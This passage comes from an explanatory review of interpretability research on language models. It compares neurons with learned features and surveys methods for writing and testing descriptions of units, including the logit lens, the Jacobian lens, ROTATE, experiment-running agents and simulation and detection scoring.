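|---|---|---|
| Straight after the subject | The parents | are |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |
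| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |

Each sentence is paired with a version that makes a singular subject plural or a plural subject singular. In all but the simplest type, a second noun could cause errors in a model that relied on any nearby noun. For each type, Arora and colleagues built circuits from the highest-scoring units and measured faithfulness and circuit completeness on new pairs.

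Earlier comparisons of neurons with learned features often treated the MLP block's outputs, the numbers it adds to the residual stream, as the neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations just before the block's final projection, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller, even though each block in this model has 14,336 such activations and only 4,096 outputs.

They suggest that the nonlinear function explains the difference because it acts on each neuron separately, which favors computations aligned with individual neurons. The final projection then mixes the neurons, so each output contains a little of many of them.

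When Arora and colleagues scored units with integrated gradients, they still needed somewhat larger circuits with neurons than with sparse autoencoder features. Scoring with RelP removed this difference, and circuits of around 200 neurons had near-perfect scores on both measures. Neurons also did well when the method used only the original sentences, without their partners, so it can be applied to ordinary text. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

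The comparison used one published set of autoencoders for Llama, with eight features for each dimension of the activations, so a different set might do better. Agreement is also a narrow behaviour, a choice between two forms of a verb in sentences built from templates. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that 200 descriptions are still a lot to read, and they call for ways to group neurons.

### Goodfire's study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

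A small circuit for one behaviour doesn't show that neurons in general have clear roles. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, addresses this more general claim in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, instead of one large one. A router selects a few experts for each token, and a shared expert also runs on every token.

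Tigges and colleagues first tested how many activations the model needs by ablating the weakest 92.2% of those in the chosen experts on each token. The loss rose by 2.9%. An original loss of 2, for example, would rise to 2.058, which means that the typical probability of the correct token would fall by about 6%. The model evidently relies mostly on the strong activations for prediction. A neuron that is weak on one token may be strong on the next, so the result doesn't show that 92.2% of the neurons are useless.

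They then counted the roles each neuron has. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, rather than only checking whether the texts that activate it have similar topics. They grouped cases with similar connections, and call these groups modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

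This approach can reveal that texts on different topics set off the same computation. The number of roles depends on how similar two sets of connections must be to count as one mode. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by Shone and Dunlap (2026), offers separate evidence from the output side, finding that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

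Cammarata gives rough percentages for neuron poles in another model, Qwen3-32B. Treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as two units, or poles, makes sense because a negative activation subtracts the vector that a positive one would add. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) split each gated neuron four ways, by the signs of the two quantities it multiplies, and found that the four combinations sometimes have quite different functions.

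Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits and depend on how many weak activations one counts. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also activates weakly on steam engines and stories about other voyages. Cammarata also started the 2023 project that described GPT-2's neurons, in which about 1.7% counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria have all changed since then, so the difference between 90% and 1.7% doesn't show how much more interpretable the neurons themselves have become.

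Tigges and colleagues also checked whether descriptions could predict a neuron's activity. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote the descriptions. A judge model then read a description and a passage, and predicted whether the neuron would fire (become strongly active). It was right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text. This is a fairly easy test, because most random passages have nothing to do with the neuron's subject. For a neuron that fires on Colorado, an overly broad description such as "places in the American West" would probably do almost as well as an accurate one.

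Simulation is more demanding. Here a model uses the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and the researchers put the predictions in place of the real activations. They measure the result by how much of the damage from ablation it repairs:

share recovered = (loss after ablation − loss with simulated activations) / restorable damage

Suppose ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, and the best possible result under the test's conditions would undo 0.008 of that increase. If the simulated activations undo 0.0058, that is 73% of the increase that could be undone but only 58% of the total increase. Goodfire's figure of 73% is a share of the increase that could be undone, and it applies where the neuron is strongly active.

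In a final test, a model used the descriptions to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that only summarised a few passages from the collection would be unlikely to produce such text.

### Larger models and other kinds of text

Goodfire's sparsity figure comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models. Of these, 17 were dense models, in which every neuron is available on every token. The replication allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss as Goodfire and measured how many neurons each model had to keep.

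Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons in all four dense families. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed on each token was much higher:

| Family | Model sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
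| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Gemma 3 needs the 286,000 neurons to predict ordinary text almost as well as before, including its grammar, topic, facts and style, whereas the 200 neurons in Arora and colleagues' circuits are enough to control a single choice between two verbs. The replication therefore makes it look harder to explain everything a large model does on a token by reading its neurons, but it doesn't rule out small circuits for particular behaviours.

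It also qualifies the result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Goodfire kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, and left the shared expert untouched. Counting the shared expert, that left about 18% of the model's active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, keeping 12% was enough to stay within the same rise in loss.

Expert neurons may look clear partly because of the router. If the router sends an expert only certain kinds of token, the expert's neurons will look selective whatever they compute. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and neurons looked almost as selective within those groups. Goodfire's model may differ because its router depends much less on which token it receives, and inneratom-ai has not yet run the test on that model.

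All these results also depend on the text used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that explanations are most valuable where a model might do something unexpected, so the choice of test passages is crucial. The post suggests trying patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, random strings of words, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It reports no experiments, so it doesn't show that Goodfire's descriptions would fail on such text. But a researcher who infers a neuron's roles from its strongest activations in one collection of text could easily miss a role that appears only in jailbreaks.

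### Learned features that copy neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 published transcoders and found many learned features that match a single neuron both in what activates them and in what they add to the output. The paper calls these neuron features. In late layers, they made up a minority of each transcoder's features but usually more than half of all its activations. The share was lower in some transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained, so it depends on the training method.

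Neuron features were also the most reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, with the same settings but different random starting weights. Even when a transcoder had about a million features, only 22,000 of them had a close match in the other transcoder, and nearly half of those were neuron features. The layer has 20,480 neuron poles. If a feature disappears when someone repeats the training, it is hard to be confident that the original model uses it.

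Transcoders came closer to reproducing the MLP block's output, but the block's strongest neurons better preserved the model's predictions after a trained linear correction to their combined output. Without that correction, the neurons did badly on both measures, so using them this way does require some training.

Another test compared how a small change in the block's input affects the block's output and the transcoder's output. Neuron features alone accounted for nearly all of the agreement between the two. This matters because many influence scores rely on sensitivity to small input changes. A feature can help reconstruct activations and still misrepresent how the block responds to its input.

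### Uses of each kind of unit

Neurons are a good starting point for explaining a specific behaviour, particularly neurons in the middle and late layers. They are part of the original model, so studying them involves no reconstruction error, and anyone with the weights can start straight away. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, by Shone and Dunlap (2026), reports that selected neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do. They also detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

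Learned features are better for narrow concepts that have no neuron of their own. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that represent 1,500 two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases, the passage that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the phrase. For neurons in dense models, the figure was close to zero. Neuron activations still distinguished texts with a phrase from texts without it almost perfectly, which shows that a unit can reliably signal something it doesn't specifically represent.

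Learned features can also separate the roles of a polysemantic neuron. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three neurons that each have other roles. Some transcoder features combine two to four neurons and respond only to red. Transcoder features help most when a neuron's weaker activations matter. Neurons and transcoder features were about equally easy to interpret at their strongest activations, but neurons were noticeably harder to interpret over their full range. A researcher who uses transcoders should train at least two and give more weight to features that recur across them. Shabalin and Piotrowski also advise against transcoders with fewer than four times as many features as the block has neurons.

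When several neurons or features perform one task together, it makes sense to explain them as a group. Earlier research traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one MLP block. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that match these neurons, and removing the features' contributions lowered the model's addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Describing only one of these neurons or features would explain only part of the calculation.

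Groups also make long lists of neurons manageable, and *ADAG* forms them automatically. But opposite effects can cancel in a group's total, as they can in an average over inputs. One description can therefore describe every member of a group only if the members are activated by similar inputs and have similar effects on the output.

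## Writing a description of a unit

Researchers used to look at examples and describe the most influential units themselves. But a language model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons, so other language models now write most of the descriptions.

### Reading the strongest examples

In the oldest procedure, which uses no second model, the researcher runs the network over a large dataset, records the unit's activation on every input, and looks for what the few inputs with the highest activations have in common. Highlighting the image region or the tokens where the activation is high makes this easier.

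The top few examples may cover only a small part of what activates the unit. Suppose a neuron is active on all the days of the week, but most strongly on "Friday". The 20 strongest examples could all contain "Friday", and the researcher would describe the neuron too narrowly. Some procedures therefore add examples with weaker activations. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that different datasets can also lead to inconsistent descriptions of the same unit.

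Strong activations are still the natural place to start. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have most of their effect on later layers when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. But 3% of a collection of 10 million tokens is 300,000 tokens, far more than 20 excerpts can show.

### Matching units to labelled images

Network Dissection, the 2017 method for labelling image units, uses a dataset in which people have already outlined and named the objects, parts, materials and colours. It works in four steps:

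1. Record the unit's activation at every position in every image, and set a threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
3. For each label, divide the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled by the number that are either marked or labelled, counting over the whole dataset.
4. Give the unit the label with the highest ratio, provided that the ratio is above 0.04.

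Suppose a unit marks 10,000 pixels, people have labelled 30,000 pixels "tree", and 8,000 pixels are in both sets. The ratio is 8,000/32,000 = 0.25, so "tree" is a good match. The minimum of 0.04 is much easier to reach. If the unit and the label each cover 10,000 pixels and share only 800, the ratio is 800/19,200, or just over 0.04, even though 92% of the pixels the unit marks don't have that label. A label from this method therefore means little without its ratio. The method also can't give a unit a label that isn't in the dataset.

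### Captions for image units

MILAN writes a phrase instead of choosing a label. Its creators asked people to describe the image regions that most activate various neurons, then trained a captioning model on the answers. To describe a new neuron, MILAN takes the 15 images that activate it most, hides everything outside the active regions, and looks for the description d with the highest value of

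log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

Here E is the set of masked images, p(d | E) is the probability of the description given those images, and p(d) is its probability for neurons in general. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty for common descriptions.

The penalty keeps MILAN from giving every neuron a vague description. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.10 given the images and 0.05 in general, while "dogs' noses" has probabilities of 0.04 and 0.002. Without the penalty, MILAN would choose "animals" because it has the higher probability given the images. With λ = 1, MILAN compares the ratios of the two probabilities, which are 2 for "animals" and 20 for "dogs' noses", and chooses "dogs' noses".

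### Showing a language model the activating text

OpenAI used a similar approach in 2023, prompting GPT-4 to write short descriptions of GPT-2's neurons. Each prompt had three parts: an instruction to summarise what the neuron responds to, a few examples with descriptions written by people, and excerpts that strongly activate the neuron. Each excerpt was a list of tokens with their activations, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10. For a neuron that responds to days of the week, part of the list might be "paid 0, on 1, Friday 9".

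Descriptions improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on the neuron's activations on them. OpenAI also found that more capable models wrote better descriptions, though GPT-4's were still worse than people's.

The research organisation Transluce later trained models specifically to write these descriptions and used them on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One model writes several descriptions of each neuron from the excerpts that activate it. In a check called simulation scoring, a second model predicts the neuron's activations from each description, and Transluce keeps the description that gives the best predictions.

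The score used to choose the best of several descriptions compares only activations, so a description gets no credit for also explaining the neuron's effect on the output. In tests by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, Transluce's descriptions were the best at identifying what activates a neuron, but descriptions based on output tokens were better at identifying its effect.

### The logit lens

As Shone and Dunlap explain, an MLP neuron affects the rest of the model by adding a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. Only the activation changes from token to token, so a researcher can study the vector without running any text through the model.

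The model turns the final residual stream into logits by normalising it and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the same matrix gives a score for every token. Applying this final step to a vector from inside the model is called the logit lens.

Take a model whose residual stream has only two numbers and whose vocabulary has four tokens. Ignoring normalisation, a neuron with the output vector (2, −1) gets these scores:

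| Token | Row of the unembedding matrix | Score |
|---|---|---|
| war | (1, −0.5) | 2.5 |
| battle | (0.8, −0.6) | 2.2 |
| the | (0.2, 0.4) | 0 |
| peace | (−0.5, 1) | −2 |

The neuron adds 7.5 to the logit for "war" and subtracts 6 from the logit for "peace" when its activation is 3. It does the opposite when its activation is −3. The researcher therefore needs to know the sign of the neuron's strong activations before deciding which end of the list to describe. For an image classifier, the list would contain classes instead of tokens.

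Researchers also apply the logit lens to the whole residual stream partway through the model. *J-Space* (2026) describes the result as the token the model would produce if all the later blocks added nothing. Reading a neuron's vector relies on the same assumption, so it shows only the neuron's direct effect on the logits.

### Descriptions from output tokens

A list of 50 tokens is evidence for a description, but someone still has to see what the tokens have in common. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give that job to a language model, GPT-4o mini. They compare two ways of making the list:

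| Method | How it finds the tokens | What the language model sees |
|---|---|---|
| VocabProj | Applies the logit lens to the unit's output vector | The 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens |
| TokenChange | Fixes the unit's activation at a high value on 32 random passages and averages the change in every logit | The 20 tokens at each end of the list |

VocabProj takes a single matrix multiplication. TokenChange requires running the model, but its list reflects effects that pass through later layers. Searching a large dataset for the strongest activations takes far more computation than either.

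Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested these methods, along with descriptions from activating text, on about 12,000 neurons and learned features in four models. To test a description against inputs, they had a language model write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first five. This test is lenient, because a description that has nothing to do with the unit could pass about half the time.

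They tested a description against the model's outputs by raising the unit's activation while the model continued openings such as "I think". They did the same with two other randomly chosen units, then asked a language model which of the three sets of texts matched the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

Descriptions from activating text did better on the input test, and descriptions from output tokens did better on the output test, in some cases by 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the evidence usually improved results on both tests. On Gemma 2, combinations beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on each test.

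Giving the language model all the raw evidence at once generally worked better on the input test, but writing separate descriptions and joining them always worked better on the output test. Asking a language model to merge the finished descriptions into one summary made them worse. It therefore seems best to describe the trigger and the effect in separate sentences.

The output test was noisy, and its results depended on the kind of unit. For units in MLP blocks, the judge chose correctly about 45% to 50% of the time, compared with about 66% for features of the residual stream. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that each MLP block changes the stream only a little, which makes its units harder to steer. A low score may therefore result from a weak effect rather than a bad description.

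They also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 learned features in Gemma 2:

| Relation between the descriptions | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| Output description is a more general version of the input description | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

The feature that is active on business competition and promotes war belongs in the second row. The comparison included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so it probably gives too favourable a picture of features in general. Even so, for more than half of the features, a single kind of description would have left something out.

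Output tokens can also help when no known text activates a feature. Up to 29% of the features in some sets learned for Gemma 2 are "dead" in this sense. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the features' output tokens to make new prompts, which activated 62% of the dead features they tried in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in MLP blocks. In 73% of the successful cases, the prompt was just a start-of-text marker and a single token. Evidently, many of these features had seemed dead only because the dataset lacked text that activates them.

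These methods can't describe everything a unit does. Some units track a token's position in the text, which a list of words can't express well. The logit lens also gave poor descriptions in early layers, which have the most computation after them.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a lens that takes the later layers into account. They call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, after the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that gives the effect of every input number on every output number. For each layer ℓ they compute

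J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| h_ℓ,t | the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t |
| h_final,t′ | the residual stream after the last layer, at position t or a later position t′ |
| J_ℓ | the average effect of a small change in the stream at layer ℓ on the final stream |
| norm | the model's final normalisation |
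| W_U | the unembedding matrix |

The average covers all pairs of positions in 1,000 passages of general text. It includes later positions because the lens is meant to find words that the model is ready to use at some point, not just as the next word. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

Later layers can completely change the description of a neuron. Suppose the neuron with the output vector (2, −1) is in an early layer, and later layers on average swap the two numbers in the stream. The J-lens then applies the unembedding matrix to (−1, 2), which gives "peace" a score of 2.5 and "war" a score of −2. The logit lens would lead to the opposite description.

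The J-lens is closely related to χ_j(f, P), the influence measure of Leino and colleagues, which is also an average of derivatives. To connect the two, let the units z_j be the individual numbers in the residual stream at layer ℓ, and let P be general text. The quantity of interest is the logit of one token, v, without the final normalisation and averaged over the current and later positions. The influences χ_j then form the row for v in the matrix W_U J_ℓ. From there, we can find the influence of a neuron whose output vector is w:

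1. Raising the neuron's activation by a small amount ε adds εw to the residual stream.
2. By the chain rule, the logit of v changes by about ε × Σ_j w_j ∂y_v/∂h_j, where y_v is that logit and h_j is number j in the stream.
3. Dividing by ε and averaging over the text gives Σ_j w_j χ_j, which is the entry for v in W_U J_ℓ w.

Apart from normalisation, the J-lens score of a neuron's output vector for a token is the neuron's influence on that token's logit, as the 2018 method defines it. The 2018 method compares units by their influence on a chosen behaviour, whereas the J-lens can produce an output-based description of a single unit by comparing its scores across tokens.

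The two methods usually average over different inputs. Leino and colleagues choose inputs that show the behaviour, such as all images of pelicans, whereas the J-lens uses general text. The J-lens therefore shows what a neuron tends to promote, which may differ from what the neuron does on a particular prompt. Effects with opposite signs can also cancel in the average, as they did for the unit that detected "good" in film reviews.

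Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in the text have very noisy gradients that spoil the average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a separate average for each group and combines the groups with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad groups. In their preliminary tests, it was more reliable than the J-lens at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

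*J-Space* compares the logit lens with the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To continue with "eight legs", the model first has to identify the animal. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top word in layers 22 to 24, followed by words such as "legs" and "claws" at layer 25.

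Changing what the J-lens finds can also change the model's answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, its answer to how many legs the animal has changed from 8 to 6. In a broader test, which included swapping France for China in questions about capitals and languages, such replacements produced the matching answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the change was twice as strong.

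Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens can name only concepts that correspond to single tokens, although they describe extensions for longer phrases. The lens's readings are mostly noise in about the first third of a model's layers. It may also miss information that the model uses but that isn't ready to be output as words.

The spider readings describe the whole residual stream at one token, not a single unit. Natural language autoencoders also do this, but in full sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. The descriptions can show what a model represents at some point in a text, but not which hidden unit is responsible.

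### The neuron that adds "John"

In the first part of their November 2026 study for the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap applied the J-lens to the output vectors of individual neurons. They wanted to know whether neurons with unrelated triggers also have unrelated effects. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

One example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It is active on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the answer to both prompts is "John", which the neuron adds. Transluce's description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

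The sign of the activation also matters here. The neuron adds "John" when its activation is negative, so someone who read only the tokens at the positive end of the list would miss the name.

A researcher who looked only at this neuron's inputs would call it polysemantic and might replace it with learned features, but one word is enough to describe its effect. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in only about 1% or fewer of Shone and Dunlap's cases, so describing neurons by their outputs is more practical than one would expect from their mixed triggers.

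The 1% figure may leave out some neurons that have more than one role. A neuron can add one concept when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, without adding both at once. The J-lens could also miss a second effect that doesn't correspond to any word, such as a change in grammar or in what later layers attend to.

Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers. This helps explain why the logit lens often works even though it ignores later computation. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A description of one of these neurons would therefore be correct but wouldn't explain how the model recalls the whole fact.

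### Splitting a neuron's weights with ROTATE

Some neurons' output lists mix several topics. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents ROTATE, a method that splits a neuron's weight vector into several directions called vocabulary channels. Each channel should promote or respond to one group of related tokens.

ROTATE looks for directions whose token scores have high kurtosis, a measure of how much a list is dominated by a few extreme values:

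kurtosis = average of (z − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

Here z is a token's score, μ is the average score and σ is the standard deviation. Ten token scores made up of one 10 and nine 0s have a kurtosis of about 8.1, while five 1s and five −1s have a kurtosis of 1. If a neuron strongly promotes a few words for one concept, its scores should look more like the first list.

Avrahamy and colleagues checked this idea on neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts. The typical neuron of this sort had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama 2 7B, and 95% in OLMo 7B.

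For a neuron's weight vector w, ROTATE finds each channel v by minimising

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first term rewards high kurtosis. The rest penalises a direction that points away from w, because the search could otherwise find a clear concept unrelated to the neuron. The constant λ sets the balance between them. After finding a channel, ROTATE masks the tokens with the most extreme scores and searches again, so it doesn't find the same channel twice. Avrahamy and colleagues repeat this 50 times for each weight vector. They chose that number in advance, so it isn't a count of the neuron's concepts.

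A neuron in a gated MLP block has separate weight vectors for reading from and writing to the residual stream. ROTATE can therefore split what activates the neuron as well as what it promotes. To test the channels on the input side, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model write 40 sentences that matched a channel's description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the matching sentences. They compared ROTATE with the learned features closest to the same weight vector:

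| Model and layer | ROTATE | Closest learned features | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

ROTATE did better in every layer tested, but more than half of its channels failed in Gemma. The comparison also covers only layers where Avrahamy and colleagues expected the weights to align well with the vocabulary.

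Removing a channel from a neuron's weight vector tests whether the channel has a causal role. If w is the weight vector and v is the channel scaled to length 1, the new vector is w − (w · v)v. In the experiments, removing a channel reduced the neuron's response to matching inputs, or its promotion of the matching concept, while largely preserving the neuron's other roles.

Avrahamy and colleagues combined the descriptions of a neuron's channels into a description of the whole neuron. In direct comparisons, these whole-neuron descriptions won two to three times as often as Transluce's descriptions or descriptions based on both activating text and output tokens. ROTATE finds the channels without running the model on any text. But to describe the channels, Avrahamy and colleagues gave the language model activating examples as well as tokens, so the descriptions depended on a dataset.

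### Agents that run experiments

All the methods so far collect evidence before anyone proposes a description. If every photograph that activates a unit shows a dog on grass, a researcher can't tell whether the unit responds to the dog, the grass or the combination. To find out, the researcher would try a photograph of a dog on sand and another of grass with no dog. An agent, a language model that can use tools and decide what to do next, can carry out such tests automatically.

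*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham et al., 2024) introduces MAIA, an agent of this kind for image networks. MAIA can look up the images that most activate a unit, generate new images, edit existing ones and measure the unit's response. It uses the results to revise its hypothesis before writing a description.

Tigges and colleagues used agents to describe language-model neurons. For a neuron that is active on texts about Colorado, an agent could replace "Colorado" with "Utah", mention Denver without naming the state, or write about mountains somewhere else. If "Utah" activates the neuron just as strongly, the description "Colorado" is too narrow. OpenAI's earlier use of counterexamples was based on the same idea, but an agent can choose each new test based on the result of the last one.

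Agents can still miss a role they never think to test. If the Colorado neuron's activating texts include none about tornadoes, the agent has little reason to try one. The neuron's output tokens might point to tornadoes, so it makes sense to give them to the agent at the start. An agent also needs many runs of the model for each unit, so it is better suited to a short list of influential units than to every neuron in a model.

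### Which kind of description to use

An input-based description is better for finding or monitoring a certain kind of text, because these tasks depend on when the unit becomes active. An output-based description is a better starting point for steering a model. Shone and Dunlap used both in the second part of their study, choosing neurons based on the passages that activated each neuron most strongly, its automated descriptions and its J-lens readings.

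Explaining why a model gave an answer also requires both what activates a unit and what the unit contributes. For neuron 2760, the explanation needs to include both that it is active on prompts about a password tool and about the fourth Gospel, and that it adds "John".

The choice of method also depends on the unit's layer. In early layers, activating text is safer evidence because the J-lens and the logit lens are both unreliable there. In middle layers, the J-lens is better than the logit lens. Near the output, the logit lens is often good enough and takes almost no compute, so a researcher can apply it to every unit and save the slower methods for the most influential ones.

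If a neuron's activating texts seem unrelated, the next step is to read its output tokens, at the end of the list that matches the sign of its strong activations. A single clear concept among these tokens may explain the mixture of texts, as "John" did. If the tokens are also a mixture, ROTATE or learned features may separate them. If no word fits, as with a unit that tracks position, an agent can vary the text and measure how the unit responds.

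## Checking a description against when the unit is active

An input-based description is a prediction that, in text nobody has checked yet, the unit will be active where the description fits and inactive elsewhere. A good test has to catch both descriptions that are too broad and descriptions that are too narrow. EleutherAI, a research group that makes open tools for this work, gives the example of a learned feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad. It has high recall, because it covers nearly all the text that activates the feature, but low precision, because much of the text it covers doesn't activate it. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" has high precision but low recall, because it is too narrow to include the cases after "won't".

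### Simulation scoring

OpenAI introduced simulation scoring in 2023 to measure how well the description alone predicts a unit's activations:

1. Choose some passages that strongly activate the unit and some random ones.
2. Give a language model the description and the passages, but not the activations.
3. Have the model predict an activation from 0 to 10 for every token.
4. Calculate the correlation between predicted and real activations over all the tokens together.

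With a for a real activation, p for a predicted one, and bars for averages, the score is:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

Here are invented activations for a neuron that responds to days of the week, with the predictions from two descriptions:

| Token | Real activation | "Days of the week" | "Nouns and verbs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| left | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Friday | 8 | 10 | 10 |
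| at | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| noon | 2 | 0 | 10 |

"Days of the week" scores 60/√(48 × 80) = 0.97, and the vaguer "nouns and verbs" scores 40/√(48 × 120) = 0.53.

The better description misses the activation on "noon", but this lowers its score only slightly because the activation is weak. "Days and times of day" covers both active tokens, but it would score only 0.79 if the model predicted 10 for each. A high simulation score therefore means that a description gets the strong activations right, though it may still be incomplete. OpenAI also warns that high-scoring descriptions could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, since they only describe a correlation.

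### Detection and fuzzing

Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* replaces these predictions with yes-or-no questions. In detection, a language model reads the description and five short passages, and decides which passages activate the unit. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passages are marked, and the model decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. If the description is "American football positions", the model should accept a passage with "tight end" marked but reject one about football coaches with "about" and "men" marked, even though the topic is right.

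The paper estimated the cost of each test with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer and 100 passages per feature. It also compared the scores for 81 descriptions with people's ratings:

| Test | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | $3,600 | 0.60 |

The simulation price applies only if the scorer can predict all the tokens in one pass, which requires access to probabilities that many commercial models don't provide. Predicting them one by one costs $18,700.

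Differences between a description's test scores can show what is wrong with it. One feature was active on "is" in phrases such as "This is needed because". Its description, "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, because it identifies the kind of word but not the contexts in which the feature is active. Another feature was described as web addresses with query parameters. This description scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. It was enough to recognise a marked address, but not to predict which part of the address would activate the feature.

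The tests also show how the choice of examples affects a description. For a feature about buffers, a description based only on the strongest examples covered things that separate or protect, and scored 0.74 on detection. A description based on examples of every strength added "Buffy" and "buff", and scored 0.93. For a feature about food, the strongest examples produced a clear description that scored 0.89, while examples of every strength produced a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54.

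Inactive passages drawn from random text are too easy to reject. Most of the features were active in less than 0.1% of the data, so a random passage would rarely contain "stop", and "the word 'stop'" would look like a precise description. The paper suggests using harder passages, taken from those that activate features with similar directions. The 95% accuracy of Tigges and colleagues' neuron descriptions has the same weakness.

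### False alarms in ordinary text

Detection tests often use equal numbers of active and inactive passages, whereas nearly all ordinary text leaves a given unit inactive. Some illustrative numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a unit is active on 1 token in 1,000. Using its description, a scorer correctly flags 95% of active tokens and wrongly flags 5% of inactive ones. On a half-and-half sample the scorer is right 95% of the time. In 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, the results would be:

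| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Inactive | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged tokens, or 1.9%, are really active. In general, if the unit is active on a fraction f of tokens, the hit rate is h and the false-alarm rate is e:

share of flagged tokens that are active = f × h / (f × h + (1 − f) × e)

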